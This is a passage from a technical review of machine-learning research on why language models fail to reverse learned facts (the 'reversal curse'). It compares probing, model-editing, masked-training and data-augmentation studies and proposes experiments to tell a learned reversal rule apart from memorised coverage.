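Now oᵀMᵀ is (1, 0), and multiplying it by Tom's vector gives 1. "Mary's husband is Tom" is therefore true under Mᵀ, which contains the same four numbers as M. This works for any vectors and any matrix, since oᵀMᵀs always equals sᵀMo.

In the successful model, the bilinear probe's accuracy on families not used to fit it peaked above 95% in the middle layers (6 to 9). The other two probes stayed near or below the one-third baseline. In the failed model, no probe found a consistent structure.

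In successful models, the translational probe worked for husbands and wives but for no other relation. A single step cannot describe parenthood, because the same step could lead from both Kyle and Katrina to their son Zachary only if the two parents were at the same point. That doesn't explain why the probe failed for brothers and sisters, since they come in pairs in these families.

Part of the bilinear probe's advantage may come from its size, since each M has 896 × 896, or about 803,000, adjustable numbers, compared with 896 for a step. But flexibility alone would not make the probe work on new families, and the same probe did poorly on the failed model.

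### Transposing and multiplying the matrices

Kim and colleagues then checked whether the fitted matrices follow the rules of family relations. In the successful model's middle layers, the transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives, and the transpose of "brother" identified sisters. The product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" identified fathers. The failed model did badly on both the transpose and product tests.

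The transpose test is weaker evidence than it seems. For each relation, the probe chooses the M that minimises

½‖X − A M Aᵀ‖² + ½λ‖M‖²,

where each row of A is one person's vector, X is a table with a 1 for every true pair, and λ penalises large entries. Every husband in these families has a matching wife, so the table for "wife" is exactly the transpose of the table for "husband". Transposing everything inside both norms leaves their values unchanged. With the same λ, the best matrix for "wife" must therefore be the transpose of the best matrix for "husband", whatever the network has learned. A model that kept separate records for the two directions would pass as well, provided that its vectors let the probe match couples at all.

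The composition test is more informative about the model, because no such shortcut guarantees that multiplying two matrices will give a third relation. However, it tests chaining relations rather than reversing one. All the probes also used families whose facts had appeared in both directions during training, so they do not show how the model stores a fact it has seen in only one direction.

### Changing a fact and checking its reverse

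The editing experiment tests more directly whether the network stores a fact and its reverse as one record or two. Kim and colleagues took a fact such as "Katrina's husband is Kyle" and trained the network to give another family member's name instead. They adjusted only the output weights of one feed-forward layer, using that single sentence, and stopped once the error was small. They repeated this for 50 facts and each of the 12 layers, then asked about related facts that should also have changed: the new husband's wife, his children, and the children's father.

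The successful and failed models both learned the edited sentence almost perfectly, but the change spread to related facts in the successful models and hardly at all in the failed ones. Edits made in layers 1 to 4 spread best, before the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to reach the layers where the network is still building its representation of a person.

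The edit trained the network only to produce the new husband's name after his wife's, yet it also changed facts that start from him. This is the study's strongest evidence for a shared record. Across models, the bilinear probe's peak accuracy predicted how well edits spread, with an R² of 0.939. That correlation could largely reflect the gap between runs that succeeded and runs that failed, since two well-separated groups produce a high correlation even if the measures are unrelated within each group.

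Pretrained models behave like the failed runs. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) built BAKE, a benchmark of false facts to edit into models. A model edited to say "Paris is the capital of England", for example, should then answer "What is the capital of England?" with "Paris". They tested nine editing methods on five models. With AlphaEdit, one of the strongest methods, Llama-3 8B recalled 98.45% of the edited facts in the direction of the edit and 0.88% in reverse. A method that put the new fact in the prompt instead reached 51.78% in reverse.

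Xu and colleagues made the benchmark demanding in one respect by keeping only questions to which the model already had an answer. "Paris" therefore has to displace "London", but an edit to the entry for Paris does not directly remove "London".

### What the family tree gives away

Reversal is easier with the invented families than it would be with randomly matched couples, because relatives share a surname and the model only has to pick a first name from three candidates.

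The model can also infer a missing fact by several routes. Zachary's father is the man whose son is Zachary, the husband of the woman whose son is Zachary, and the man whose daughter is Zachary's sister. All of these routes require some reversal. Without the father and mother facts, the remaining relations lead from a person only to a spouse, a sibling or a child, so no chain of them read forwards leads from a child to a parent. The closest the model could come to avoiding reversal would be to recall the family's three fathers and check which one has a son called Zachary, much as a model can check the options in a multiple-choice question.

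The identical trees may matter more. A model could store a family by assigning its ten members to ten places, such as "son of the younger couple". All 36 facts follow from those places, including the 12 that training left out. The probe's success on new families suggests that the model does this, because a matrix fitted to one set of people can work for another only if their vectors have something in common, which is probably their place in the tree.

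Weight decay would then tend to favour the solution that also reverses facts, since it stores ten placements instead of 24 or 36 separate entries. A randomly matched couple offers no such saving, because there is no tree to place Tom and Mary in and the model can only store the pairing itself. The age comparisons in the experiments on grokked circuits allowed a similar saving, since storing one age per person is enough to work out every comparison.

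The missing facts were not strictly one-directional either, for the same reason as in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. The researchers shuffled the sentences in each family's document, so the network sometimes had to produce "Kyle" just after a sentence about Zachary, even in families where no sentence named Kyle as anyone's father. Experiments with masked training suggest this could make a large difference.

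### Which name the model has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two kinds of masked training. One used BERT-style models, which read the whole sentence at once and fill in hidden tokens. The other used a left-to-right model but placed a partly hidden copy of each sentence before the complete one. To reproduce "Tom's wife is Mary" after a copy in which "Tom" is hidden, the model must produce "Tom" from text that already contains "Mary".

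Training included both directions of some facts and only one direction of others, whose reverses were held out. The last column gives the result when training never hid the name that a reversed question asks for.

| Dataset | BERT-style | Left-to-right with hidden copy | Name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol facts from *Latent learning* | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
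| Berglund's invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero on all three datasets. The middle columns are an unfair comparison of the two kinds of masking, because on the lower two datasets the BERT model had 340 million parameters and the left-to-right model, Gemma 3, had four billion. The last column is the most important because it shows that hiding only the relation or the second name did not improve reversal.

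The researchers also varied which parts of the symbol facts they hid. Hiding the first name was enough for the left-to-right model to have some success. The BERT-style model succeeded reliably only if they hid both names, at different times, during training.

Another variant applied the same idea to the forward direction. A BERT-style model was trained on complete facts in which the second name was never hidden, so it used the name as a clue but never had to predict it. When later asked to supply that name, it scored 0%. These models did not learn to produce a name such as "Mary" by using it as a clue.

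Masked training might have taught the models only that two names belong together. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues took facts like "femp are more dangerous than glon" and asked what glon are more dangerous than. A model that had learned only to associate the names would answer "femp", but neither kind of model ever did. The researchers acknowledge that the BERT-style model could count as having learned what a reversed fact means if judged only by its answers, and that how it stores the fact is a separate question.

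### What distances between states can show

To study how models store facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared states inside the feed-forward layers at the point where the model gives its answer. For the couple, they would compare the state that yields "Mary" in the forward question with the state that yields "Tom" in the reversed one. They measured cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and averaged it over 20 facts. They reasoned that if the model held a single record of each fact for both directions, the states for a fact and its reverse should be closer together than those for unrelated facts.

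In the BERT-style model, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact. In the left-to-right model, facts about the same first name were closer together, but a fact was still far from its reverse.

Two states can be far apart and still have a regular link, such as a fixed step that turns any fact into its reverse. The researchers tested for this with difference vectors,

Δ(reverse) = state(fact) − state(its reverse)

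Δ(other) = state(fact) − state(another fact),

and fitted a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. In the left-to-right model, the step to the reverse looked no different from a step to an unrelated fact. In the BERT-style model, the probe mainly confused it with a step to another fact about the same first name. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models behave as if they store the two directions as separate entries.

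Both tests can miss a single record that answers both questions, as the small matrix from earlier shows. It stores the marriage once. The forward question gives sᵀM = (0, 1), which matches Mary, and the reversed question gives oᵀMᵀ = (1, 0), which matches Tom. These answer states have to differ because they stand for different people, and they are at right angles, as far apart as unrelated vectors typically are. The difference between them is Mary's vector minus Tom's, and if couples are matched at random, such differences have no common direction for a linear probe to detect.

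A model with one record per couple could therefore produce the same pattern of distances and probe failure. Coda-Forno and colleagues leave open the possibility of a nonlinear mapping, but both tests can miss a shared record even if it is as simple as one matrix. The measurements are evidence against a single vector that represents a fact in both directions, but much weaker evidence against a single set of weights used for both.

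### Editing models trained with masks

Editing avoids this problem because researchers change what a model stores and then test the effect on its answers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) edited two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and tested them on BAKE.

Causal tracing located where the models look facts up. In the first attention layer, the wording of the relation moves into the position of whichever name is visible. The feed-forward steps of the next eight layers then look up the fact from this mixture of name and relation. Restoring the states of these early layers recovered about 94% of the answer's lost probability. When the subject was hidden, the same process ran from the object's position, so questions about Tom's wife and Mary's husband use different lookup keys.

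| Edit | LLaDA: reversed questions | Dream: reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward entry only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse entries | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both, fitted to several partly hidden versions | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edits succeeded about 95% of the time but had no effect on reversed questions until the researchers also installed a reverse entry. In LLaDA, a reversed question activated 8% of a forward edit on average, compared with 56% once the reverse entry was in place. This editor writes an answer under a particular key, so it might miss a connection that ordinary training would use. But constrained fine-tuning on the forward statement didn't help either, and slightly lowered scores on reversed questions.

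However, forward edits alone raised scores on yes-or-no questions like "Is Paris the capital of England?" by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream. These questions contain both names, so a model can use the forward entry to answer them.

Guo and colleagues provide causal evidence that models trained with masks store a fact as two entries. Their result is compatible with *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, which attributes the benefit of masked training to shared weights. In this account, restoring a hidden "Tom" strengthens a link from Mary to Tom that the model can reuse when the word order changes. The forward edits hid only the object, so they gave the model no practice at restoring the subject.

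### When the vectors themselves hold the facts

A network can also store links between entities in the arrangement of their vectors. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast two kinds of memory. In associative memory, the vectors Φ are arbitrary labels and a matrix W lists which of them go together:

score(v | u) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

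In geometric memory there is no list, and the positions of the vectors carry the information:

score(v | u) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

The matrix W can contain an entry from Tom to Mary without one from Mary to Tom, as in the theory of Zhu and colleagues. In contrast, Φ(u) · Φ(v) always equals Φ(v) · Φ(u), so a purely geometric memory would reverse every link it stored. This would include links that have no valid reverse, because the formula doesn't take the relation into account. The matrices that Kim and colleagues fitted combine the two ideas, since the vectors for people are informative and each relation has its own matrix.

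The main experiments used graphs in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. The networks memorised the individual links, trained on some complete paths, and then had to name the first point on an unseen path, given only its end. A network that stored the links as a lookup table would have to trace up to ten of them backwards without writing out the steps, which should be extremely hard to learn. Transformers still learned to do the task on graphs with as many as 50,000 points. The vectors for points on the same path had moved close together, even in networks trained only on single links.

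Even with this organisation, the large networks still needed reversed data. When trained only on forward links, they struggled to trace paths in either direction. When trained only on reverse links, they had some success tracing a path back from its end, but not forward. On tiny graphs, links in one direction were enough for the geometric arrangement to form, though this result concerns the layout of the vectors and does not show whether the network could answer questions in the missing direction. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not know whether reversed links matter because of the graph's size or because finding a path requires retrieving links in both directions.

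The layout develops in a way that resembles grokking. On tiny graphs, a network with frozen vectors could memorise every link in two training steps. With trainable vectors, the geometric arrangement took 100 to 200 steps to appear, long after a lookup table would have fitted the data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe this as a minimal case of grokking, although the late change is in the network's internals, not in its accuracy on unseen questions. Weight decay strengthened the geometry but was not essential. In one setting, with large initial vectors and a low learning rate, the network kept a pure lookup table, and adding strong weight decay made its solution more geometric.

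### A measurement for both kinds of model

The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Coda-Forno and colleagues can both be right. Kim and colleagues trained left-to-right models on families with the same tree structure and found that strong weight decay could produce shared structure in the models. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to restore hidden names, mostly in facts linking arbitrary entities, and found no sign that the two directions were connected. Neither study's tests would work well on the other's models. A bilinear probe fitted to some randomly paired couples can't generalize to new ones, and answer states can be far apart even in a model with shared storage.

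Gradients offer a common measure. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, ask when a small change to a network's weights will automatically carry over from one statement to another. If φ(q) is the gradient of the score for statement q, a small change Δθ to the weights changes that score by about

φ(q) · Δθ.

A fact and its reverse must have the same gradient if every possible change is to affect them equally. This provably requires each part of the gradient either to not depend on the order of the two entities or the direction of the relation, or to change sign when the entities swap places and change back when the relation is replaced by its inverse.

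In the small example, the gradient of sᵀMo with respect to M is soᵀ, and so is the gradient of oᵀMᵀs. The cosine between them is 1, so any change to M affects both directions equally. If the reverse had its own matrix N, the forward gradient would involve only M and the reverse gradient only N, so their cosine would be 0 and training one direction would not affect the other. The cosine between gradients can therefore distinguish shared from separate storage even where the answer states look identical.

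In Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, Chang and colleagues found cosines of about 0.85 between the gradients of facts and their negations, although a consistent update would need −1. Statements that share most of their words evidently have similar gradients whether or not they agree, so a test of reversal would need more than a high cosine. It would also need a control that uses the same names in a false statement. For example, the gradient of "Tom's wife is Mary" should have a much higher cosine with that of "Mary's husband is Tom" than with that of "Mary's wife is Tom".

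The cleanest comparison would train both kinds of model on the same randomly matched couples, then update each on forward facts alone, without asking for the first name. It would report the change in the reversed answer's score divided by the change in the forward answer's score, minus the same ratio for the false statement. Kim et al. and Guo et al. have run edits of roughly this kind, but on different facts and with different editing methods.

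Gradient overlap describes only small changes around the current weights. Chang and colleagues note that longer training can alter the gradients themselves, so low overlap at one point in training would not rule out a slow reorganisation like the one in networks that grok addition. Researchers could look for such a reorganisation by tracking the overlap throughout training. Unlike the progress measures for addition, which required knowing the finished circuit, the overlap could be computed in a network that still fails every reversed question.

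## What adding training data does and does not fix

Developers who want a model to answer reversed questions can add text that states the facts in the missing direction. This usually works for the facts in the added text, but whether it also helps the model reverse other facts is harder to establish. If it does, a modest sample of reversed facts could fix the problem for everything the model knows. Otherwise, developers have to add every reversed fact they want the model to know.

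### Reversed copies of the text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every passage twice, once as written and once backwards. The models still read from left to right. Reversing "Tom Reed is the husband of Mary Hall" word by word gives "Hall Mary of husband the is Reed Tom", which trains the model to produce his name backwards. Keeping the names whole gives "Mary Hall of husband the is Tom Reed". This is ungrammatical, but it trains the model to produce "Tom Reed" after "Mary Hall", which the original never does. Another version, which needs no software to find names, cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses their order, with new cuts on every pass.

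The first test of reversing the training text used 10,000 randomly matched pairs of symbols, with names of two to five words. The training data included every forward statement and half of the backward ones, and the model was tested on the other half. Ordinary training scored 0%, even though the model saw 5,000 pairs in both directions and could have learned the rule from them. Reversing the text word by word scored 95.8% with two-word names but only 2.0% with five-word names. Reversing the text while keeping each name intact scored 100% at every length.

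These networks did generalise from scrambled wording to normal wording. For a test pair, they had seen "a has a feature b" and the scrambled "b feature a has a", but never the normal backward sentence, "b is a feature of a". In both backward wordings, though, b comes first and a is the answer, so the networks could look up the fact from b, the name in the question.

They also fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters on invented celebrities like those of Berglund and colleagues. The scores are percentages of correct answers in the direction missing from the original text:

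| Fine-tuning data | Name first in training, asked for the name | Description first in training, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| With reversed copies, names kept whole | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| With reversed copies, random chunks of up to 25 tokens | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Keeping only names whole doesn't help with descriptions, because it still scrambles the words of each description. Splitting the text into random chunks works when the chunks are long enough to hold the whole answer.

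A model trained on reversed text learns to give a name only from the full set of clues that come before it. In tests on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of invented people, adding reversed copies that kept names whole to the training data raised accuracy at naming the person from 0% to 99.0% when the question gave all six details. When the question gave only the birth date, accuracy stayed at 0%, although each birth date was in the reversed text. Golovneva and her co-authors explain that the name comes after all the other details in a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together.

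Reversed copies also helped in pretraining, but much less. A model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text and the same trillion reversed. Names were kept whole in 5% of the reversed text, and the rest was reversed word by word. Given a celebrity's parent, this model named the celebrity 3.6% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 0.9% for a model trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. Within ten attempts, the figures were 10.4% and 3.9%. The scores were low partly because the models were small, and the scores were still rising when training stopped.

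Over nine standard benchmarks of general ability, a model trained with copies of its text reversed in random chunks averaged 48.8%. A model that saw the same text only forwards averaged 47.5%, and one that used the same amount of computation on twice as much ordinary text averaged 49.4%. Reversed copies are therefore a reasonable use of computation when text is scarce, but more ordinary text works slightly better when it is available.

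In an appendix ablation by Golovneva and colleagues, pretraining on a trillion reversed tokens did not teach the model to reverse facts that had no reversed copy. After ordinary fine-tuning on the invented celebrities, it scored 0.0% on the missing names and 0.3% on the missing descriptions. When the fine-tuning data also included reversed copies, the same model got 78.3% of the names right.

So training on a vast amount of reversed text did not give the model a general habit of storing new facts in both directions. But the test is somewhat unfair, because reversed text doesn't restate facts in the opposite direction in normal language. Its odd grammar makes it easy to recognise, and the researchers compare it to a second language. A model could learn that in reversed text, names depend on what follows them, without applying this to normal sentences.

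### Reverses written by a model

A language model can usually reverse a fact that is in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used this ability to produce training data. They gave a model the facts, had it write down what followed, and added the results to the fine-tuning set. With one prompt, they had the model work on each sentence separately. With another, they gave it the entire training set along with one document and asked for all the consequences of that document.

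The single-sentence prompt included worked examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", so the researchers showed the model that they wanted reversals instead of leaving it to discover which inferences would be useful. The prompt with the whole training set gave no such examples and generally produced the best results on their benchmark of invented categories.

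They compared three ways of giving a model the same facts: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with the added inferences, and putting the facts in the prompt. On Berglund's celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning produced almost no correct reversals, while the other two methods came close to a perfect score. On comparisons of nonsense words, putting the facts in the prompt helped less, and fine-tuning with added inferences did best. The nonsense words seem to be part of the reason, because replacing the celebrities' names with invented words also made it much harder for the model to use facts from the prompt. On the invented categories, fine-tuning with added inferences often did better than putting the facts in the prompt. It also helped a smaller model, even though that model sometimes did worse with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

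The layout of the added text mattered too. Splitting documents into separate sentences consistently improved the results when the data included added inferences, but sometimes made them worse when it didn't. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they did not test directly. If a document contains "Tom's wife is Mary" followed by "Mary's husband is Tom", the model can predict "Tom" by looking back at the first sentence, which reduces the need to store the reverse in its weights.

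In one experiment, a model given ordinary fine-tuning always preferred names it had practised producing, whatever the question. Practice at producing the other names might therefore help. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* included 120 training items that asked for a random celebrity's name and gave no description. The model still failed to name celebrities from their descriptions, even with 16 attempts per question. Evidently, the model must also learn to link each name to its description.

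That paper contains the most direct test of facts for which no inferences were added. The researchers built two separate sets of 350 invented categories and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about each. They added model-written inferences for one set only. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Even on the first set, the added data only slightly improved the reversals that allowed no indirect route. The researchers think this gain came mostly from added sentences that happened to match the test questions exactly.

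The two sets differed in two ways besides their names. Five of the seven kinds of category had a different type of property in the second set, and the researchers gave each set its own prompt prefix to keep their facts apart. Both differences could have made it harder for anything learned on one set to carry over to the other, but a model that had learned a general rule for reversal should still have shown some improvement.

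Adding questions and answers about part of a text can improve a model's answers about the rest, as long as the questions aren't reversed. In *DKL* (2026), models trained on a book together with questions and answers about its first three chapters also did better on questions about chapters four and five than models trained on the book alone. This is probably because ordinary training had already stored those facts under the names in the questions, so the models mainly had to learn how to answer questions about a text they had learned. For a reversed question, the fact is stored under the wrong name, and practice with other questions doesn't change that.

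### More inferred facts about real places and people

The grokking experiments on two-step questions suggest that adding enough inferred facts could make the network switch to a rule. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci tried this on questions based on Wikipedia in *Grokking in the Wild* (2025). The original data had only about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts (a ratio φ of about 0.5), so they used language models to generate more of both.

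One task was to judge whether two places were in the same country. The researchers expanded 120 atomic facts to 1,000 and 60 inferred facts to 8,000, which raised φ to 8. The other task was to chain facts, for example to find the nationality of someone's spouse. For this task, they expanded 200 atomic facts to 800 and 100 inferred facts to 5,000, which raised φ to 6.25. They trained eight-layer GPT-2-style networks from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps and reported the best of three runs.

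| Task | In-distribution, with added data | Out-of-distribution, original data | Out-of-distribution, with added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two places | 100% | 59% | 96% |
| Chaining facts | 93% | 3% | 7% |

The gain on comparisons is impressive, but the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. As with invented facts, accuracy on untouched facts improved only on the task where the network can look up both facts in the same layers.

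Abramov and colleagues also claim in their abstract that even factually wrong synthetic data can strengthen reasoning. This could be true, because whether a town is really in France makes no difference to a network trained from scratch, as long as the inferred answers agree with the stated facts. But they report no comparison between networks trained on true additions and networks trained on false ones. They asked the model that generated locations for real places, so at least some of the false statements were probably its mistakes. They leave the effect on factual accuracy to future work and warn that false additions could overwrite genuine knowledge.

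If the claim holds, invented couples would be as good as real ones for teaching that "husband" is the inverse of "wife", and a developer could produce millions of them without knowing who is married to whom. But Golovneva and colleagues used symbol pairs that were in effect invented couples, and training an ordinary left-to-right network on 5,000 of them in both directions did not teach it to reverse the rest.

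### Statements that connect two relations

Another approach is to tell the model how two relations are connected. *DiffER* does this for masked diffusion models. Its training items name both people and hide only the relation word, as in "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's ___", where the model must fill in "child".

The researchers first trained LLaDA, a model with eight billion parameters, on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B". They then added 200 connecting items, gave 200 pairs in both directions, and changed the masking so that it hid either all of a name or none of it. After fine-tuning the model on questions that gave the child and asked for the parent, they tested it on questions that gave the parent and asked for the child. Accuracy was 46.73% without the changes and 49.83% with them. For companies and their chief executives, accuracy on questions that gave the executive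 and asked for the company rose from 0.35% to 2.71%.

| Change made on its own | "Who is B's child?" |
|---|---|
| None | 46.73% |
| 200 pairs in both directions | 47.79% |
| Hiding whole names | 48.84% |
| 200 connecting items | 49.17% |

*DiffER* credits the improvement mainly to the added relational data. But hiding whole names, which adds no data, worked almost as well as the connecting items. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that hiding only the relation did not teach models to reverse facts, which fits the weak effect of those items.

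It is also unclear whether the added data helped with any fact that was still given in only one direction. The 200 pairs given in both directions came from the same 1,513 parent-and-child facts. The scores correspond to 707 and 754 correct answers out of 1,513, a gain of 47, which suggests that the test included those pairs. For companies, the gain was 40 out of 1,697, again with 200 pairs given in both directions. In each case, those 200 pairs alone could account for the gain. LLaDA may also have known some of the parent-and-child answers from pretraining, because they concern real people, such as Johnny Depp and his daughter.

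### How much a reversal rule can save

Adding some facts to the training data in both directions rarely helps a network reverse other facts. This may be partly because the network saves little storage by learning the reversal rule. We can estimate the saving with the storage count used earlier for two-step questions.

Suppose that training contains M facts and the reverses of some of them, so that φ is the share of facts with a reverse in training. A network that memorises everything stores M(1 + φ) items. A network that stores each fact once and can read it from either end needs M items plus the cost of the rule, R. The ratio between the two is

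M(1 + φ) / (M + R),

which is always below 2. The rule is cheaper only if φM is greater than R, meaning that the reverses in training outnumber the items' worth of weight that the rule itself takes up. A network therefore needs some minimum number of two-direction pairs before the rule pays off. Beyond that, more pairs bring the ratio closer to 2 but never past it.

The table below compares three cases of reversal with the two-step questions of Wang and colleagues. It uses R = 0, which makes the rule look better than it otherwise would.

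| Training data | Atomic facts | Inferred facts in training | Items to memorise | Items for the rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol pairs, half of them reversed | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Symbol facts from *Latent learning* | 20,000 | 19,800 | 39,800 | 20,000 | 1.99 |
| The same, ten times larger | 200,000 | 198,000 | 398,000 | 200,000 | 1.99 |
| Two-step questions, φ = 7.2 | 40,000 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 80,000 | 3.9 |
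| Two-step questions, φ = 18 | 40,000 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 80,000 | 9.1 |

A fact can take part in many two-step questions but has at most one reverse. Abramov and colleagues show that in a large random network of facts, with b facts per entity, φ can reach about b for two-step questions and b² for three-step ones. Adding facts about the same entities therefore makes the rule for chaining steadily more useful to learn, but leaves φ for reversal unchanged.

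Even a ratio of 2 depends on the network being able to retrieve a single stored fact from either partner's name. If it has to store a second copy under the other partner's name, the rule saves no storage, as the section on grokked circuits explained.

For a fact seen in only one direction, storing a second, reversed copy would only add weight. Tom and Mary can benefit only if other couples have already pushed the network into a shared format, in which the forward fact can be read backwards without extra weight. Adding reversed statements to the training data should therefore help with the facts they state. It should help with other facts either a great deal or hardly at all.

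### Where the count fits the results and where it fails

In most of the results so far, added training data helped only with the facts it covered. Reversed copies raised scores on the invented celebrities from zero to as much as 99%, but reversed pretraining did not improve scores on celebrities without such copies. Model-written inferences about one set of categories did not help with the other set. In *Latent learning*, training on 19,800 reversed facts left scores on the remaining 200 near zero.

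These failures don't confirm the count, because each has other possible explanations. In the symbol task, for example, the names had at least two words, and names that long were enough to prevent reversal in Wang and Sun's networks even after three million steps. Ordinary training also lasted only about 7,300 steps (500 passes over 15,000 sentences in batches of 1,024), far fewer than many networks need to grok.

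A more serious problem is that the size of the saving does not predict which networks succeed. Wang and Sun's networks with one vector per entity got most of the missing reverses right. About five eighths of their facts had a reverse in training, if both sets of entities had similar numbers of facts, which gives a ratio of at most about 1.6. The network in *Latent learning* failed even with a ratio of up to 1.99. It seems to matter more whether the network can easily reach a shared format. Using a single vector for each entity in both questions and answers may make that format easy to find, so even a modest saving could be enough.

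The count also assumes that every item takes the same amount of storage and that different couples share no structure. Neither is true of Kim and colleagues' invented families, whose identical trees may allow a much larger saving. Real knowledge lies in between. A marriage is close to an arbitrary pairing, but family trees, addresses and job titles overlap, which could allow savings larger than a factor of two.

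Other pressures can also change what a network stores. The identity statements in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* helped a small model reverse facts by acting on its tendency to learn matrices with shared patterns, which counting the stored items does not capture. A large model with weak weight decay may have so much spare capacity that there is little pressure to store facts compactly.

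Many relations are not one-to-one, and others, such as "admires", don't hold in both directions. A network that used a single reversal rule would need exceptions for these relations, and the exceptions would increase R.

### The case for adding data anyway

A list of M facts has at most M reverses, so adding them all to the training data at most doubles the list. This limit makes the reverses easy for a developer to cover, but it also means a network gains little by learning the general rule. For a known relation, one sentence template is enough to generate the reverses. A company that maintains a table of chief executives can generate "The chief executive of X is Y" and "Y is the chief executive of X" from every row. A user who asks either question then gets the right answer, whether the model stored one record or two.

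Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, added knowledge to language models by generating large amounts of text from a small set of carefully designed prompts, and this simple method outperformed several more elaborate ones. Methods that used reinforcement learning to generate the text produced data that became less varied as the amount grew, and the advantage of multi-stage prompting could disappear once the simple prompts were well tuned. *SPA* is about adding knowledge in general, but its results suggest that developers don't need a complicated system to cover the questions they expect.

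Adding training data also has an advantage over retrieving documents when a question is asked, because retrieval can miss the right document and a model with the reversed fact in its weights doesn't need one. Lampinen and colleagues, who argue for retrieval in *Latent learning*, accept this point and expect the two methods to complement each other.

They object to added data mainly because someone has to guess in advance which questions will matter. This is manageable for reverses alone, but the number of possible questions grows quickly when facts are combined. In the dataset of Wang and colleagues, 2,000 entities are each the subject of 20 facts and, on average, the object of another 20, so there are 40,000 facts and 40,000 reverses. If each step of a two-step question can run in either direction, there are about 2,000 × 40 × 40 = 3.2 million such questions, and a third step raises the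 number to 128 million. A model that had learned to reverse and chain facts would not need any of these questions in its training data.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* adds that the work of supplying extra training data must be repeated for every new kind of inference and every new fact. Someone must also identify which parts of a text state a reversible relation. *DiffER* starts from structured lists of facts and acknowledges that finding and reversing the relations implied in ordinary web text is much harder. The web is least likely to state rare facts in both directions, and developers are also least likely to have those facts in a table.

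There may be a cost after training as well, because a second record is one more entry to correct whenever a fact changes.

### Telling coverage from a learned rule

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model has memorised the added reverses or learned to reverse facts. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 randomly matched couples and includes the reverses of 8,000. If the model memorises those reverses and learns nothing else, it scores 80% on reversed questions about all the couples. This looks like a substantial repair, but the model scores zero on the 2,000 couples whose reverses it didn't see.

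A better test would score three groups separately: couples given in both directions, couples given only forwards, and new couples taught later, also only forwards. It would also vary the share of couples given in both directions. If the model only memorised the couples, the overall score would rise with that share, while the scores for one-direction couples would stay near zero. If it learned a rule, the scores for one-direction couples would rise too, perhaps long after the model had fitted the training data.

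Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- The model should practise producing every name in unrelated sentences, so that an unfamiliar answer can't explain a failure.
- Any model that writes the added data must not see the one-direction couples, or it may supply their reverses.
- Training should include some relations with no valid reverse, such as "admires". A model that answers "Tom" when asked whom Mary admires has learned only that the two names belong together.

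Parts of this test have already been run. *Latent learning* measured the one-direction score with almost every other reverse in training and found it near zero. Golovneva and colleagues in effect measured the score for facts taught later, which was also near zero, though their reversed text did not teach inverse relations in normal language. Neither study shows what longer training would do. The work on "fake" grokking also showed that brief fine-tuning can underestimate what a network would eventually do with new facts, so the score for new couples should be measured in a separate, long training run.

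The most useful version of the experiment would start from a pretrained model, use ordinary names of several tokens, and train for many times the number of steps needed to fit the training data, at several strengths of weight decay. If the score on couples seen in only one direction stayed at zero throughout, even with thousands of other couples shown in both directions, developers would have good reason to assume that added data teaches only the reversals it contains, and to include every one they need.
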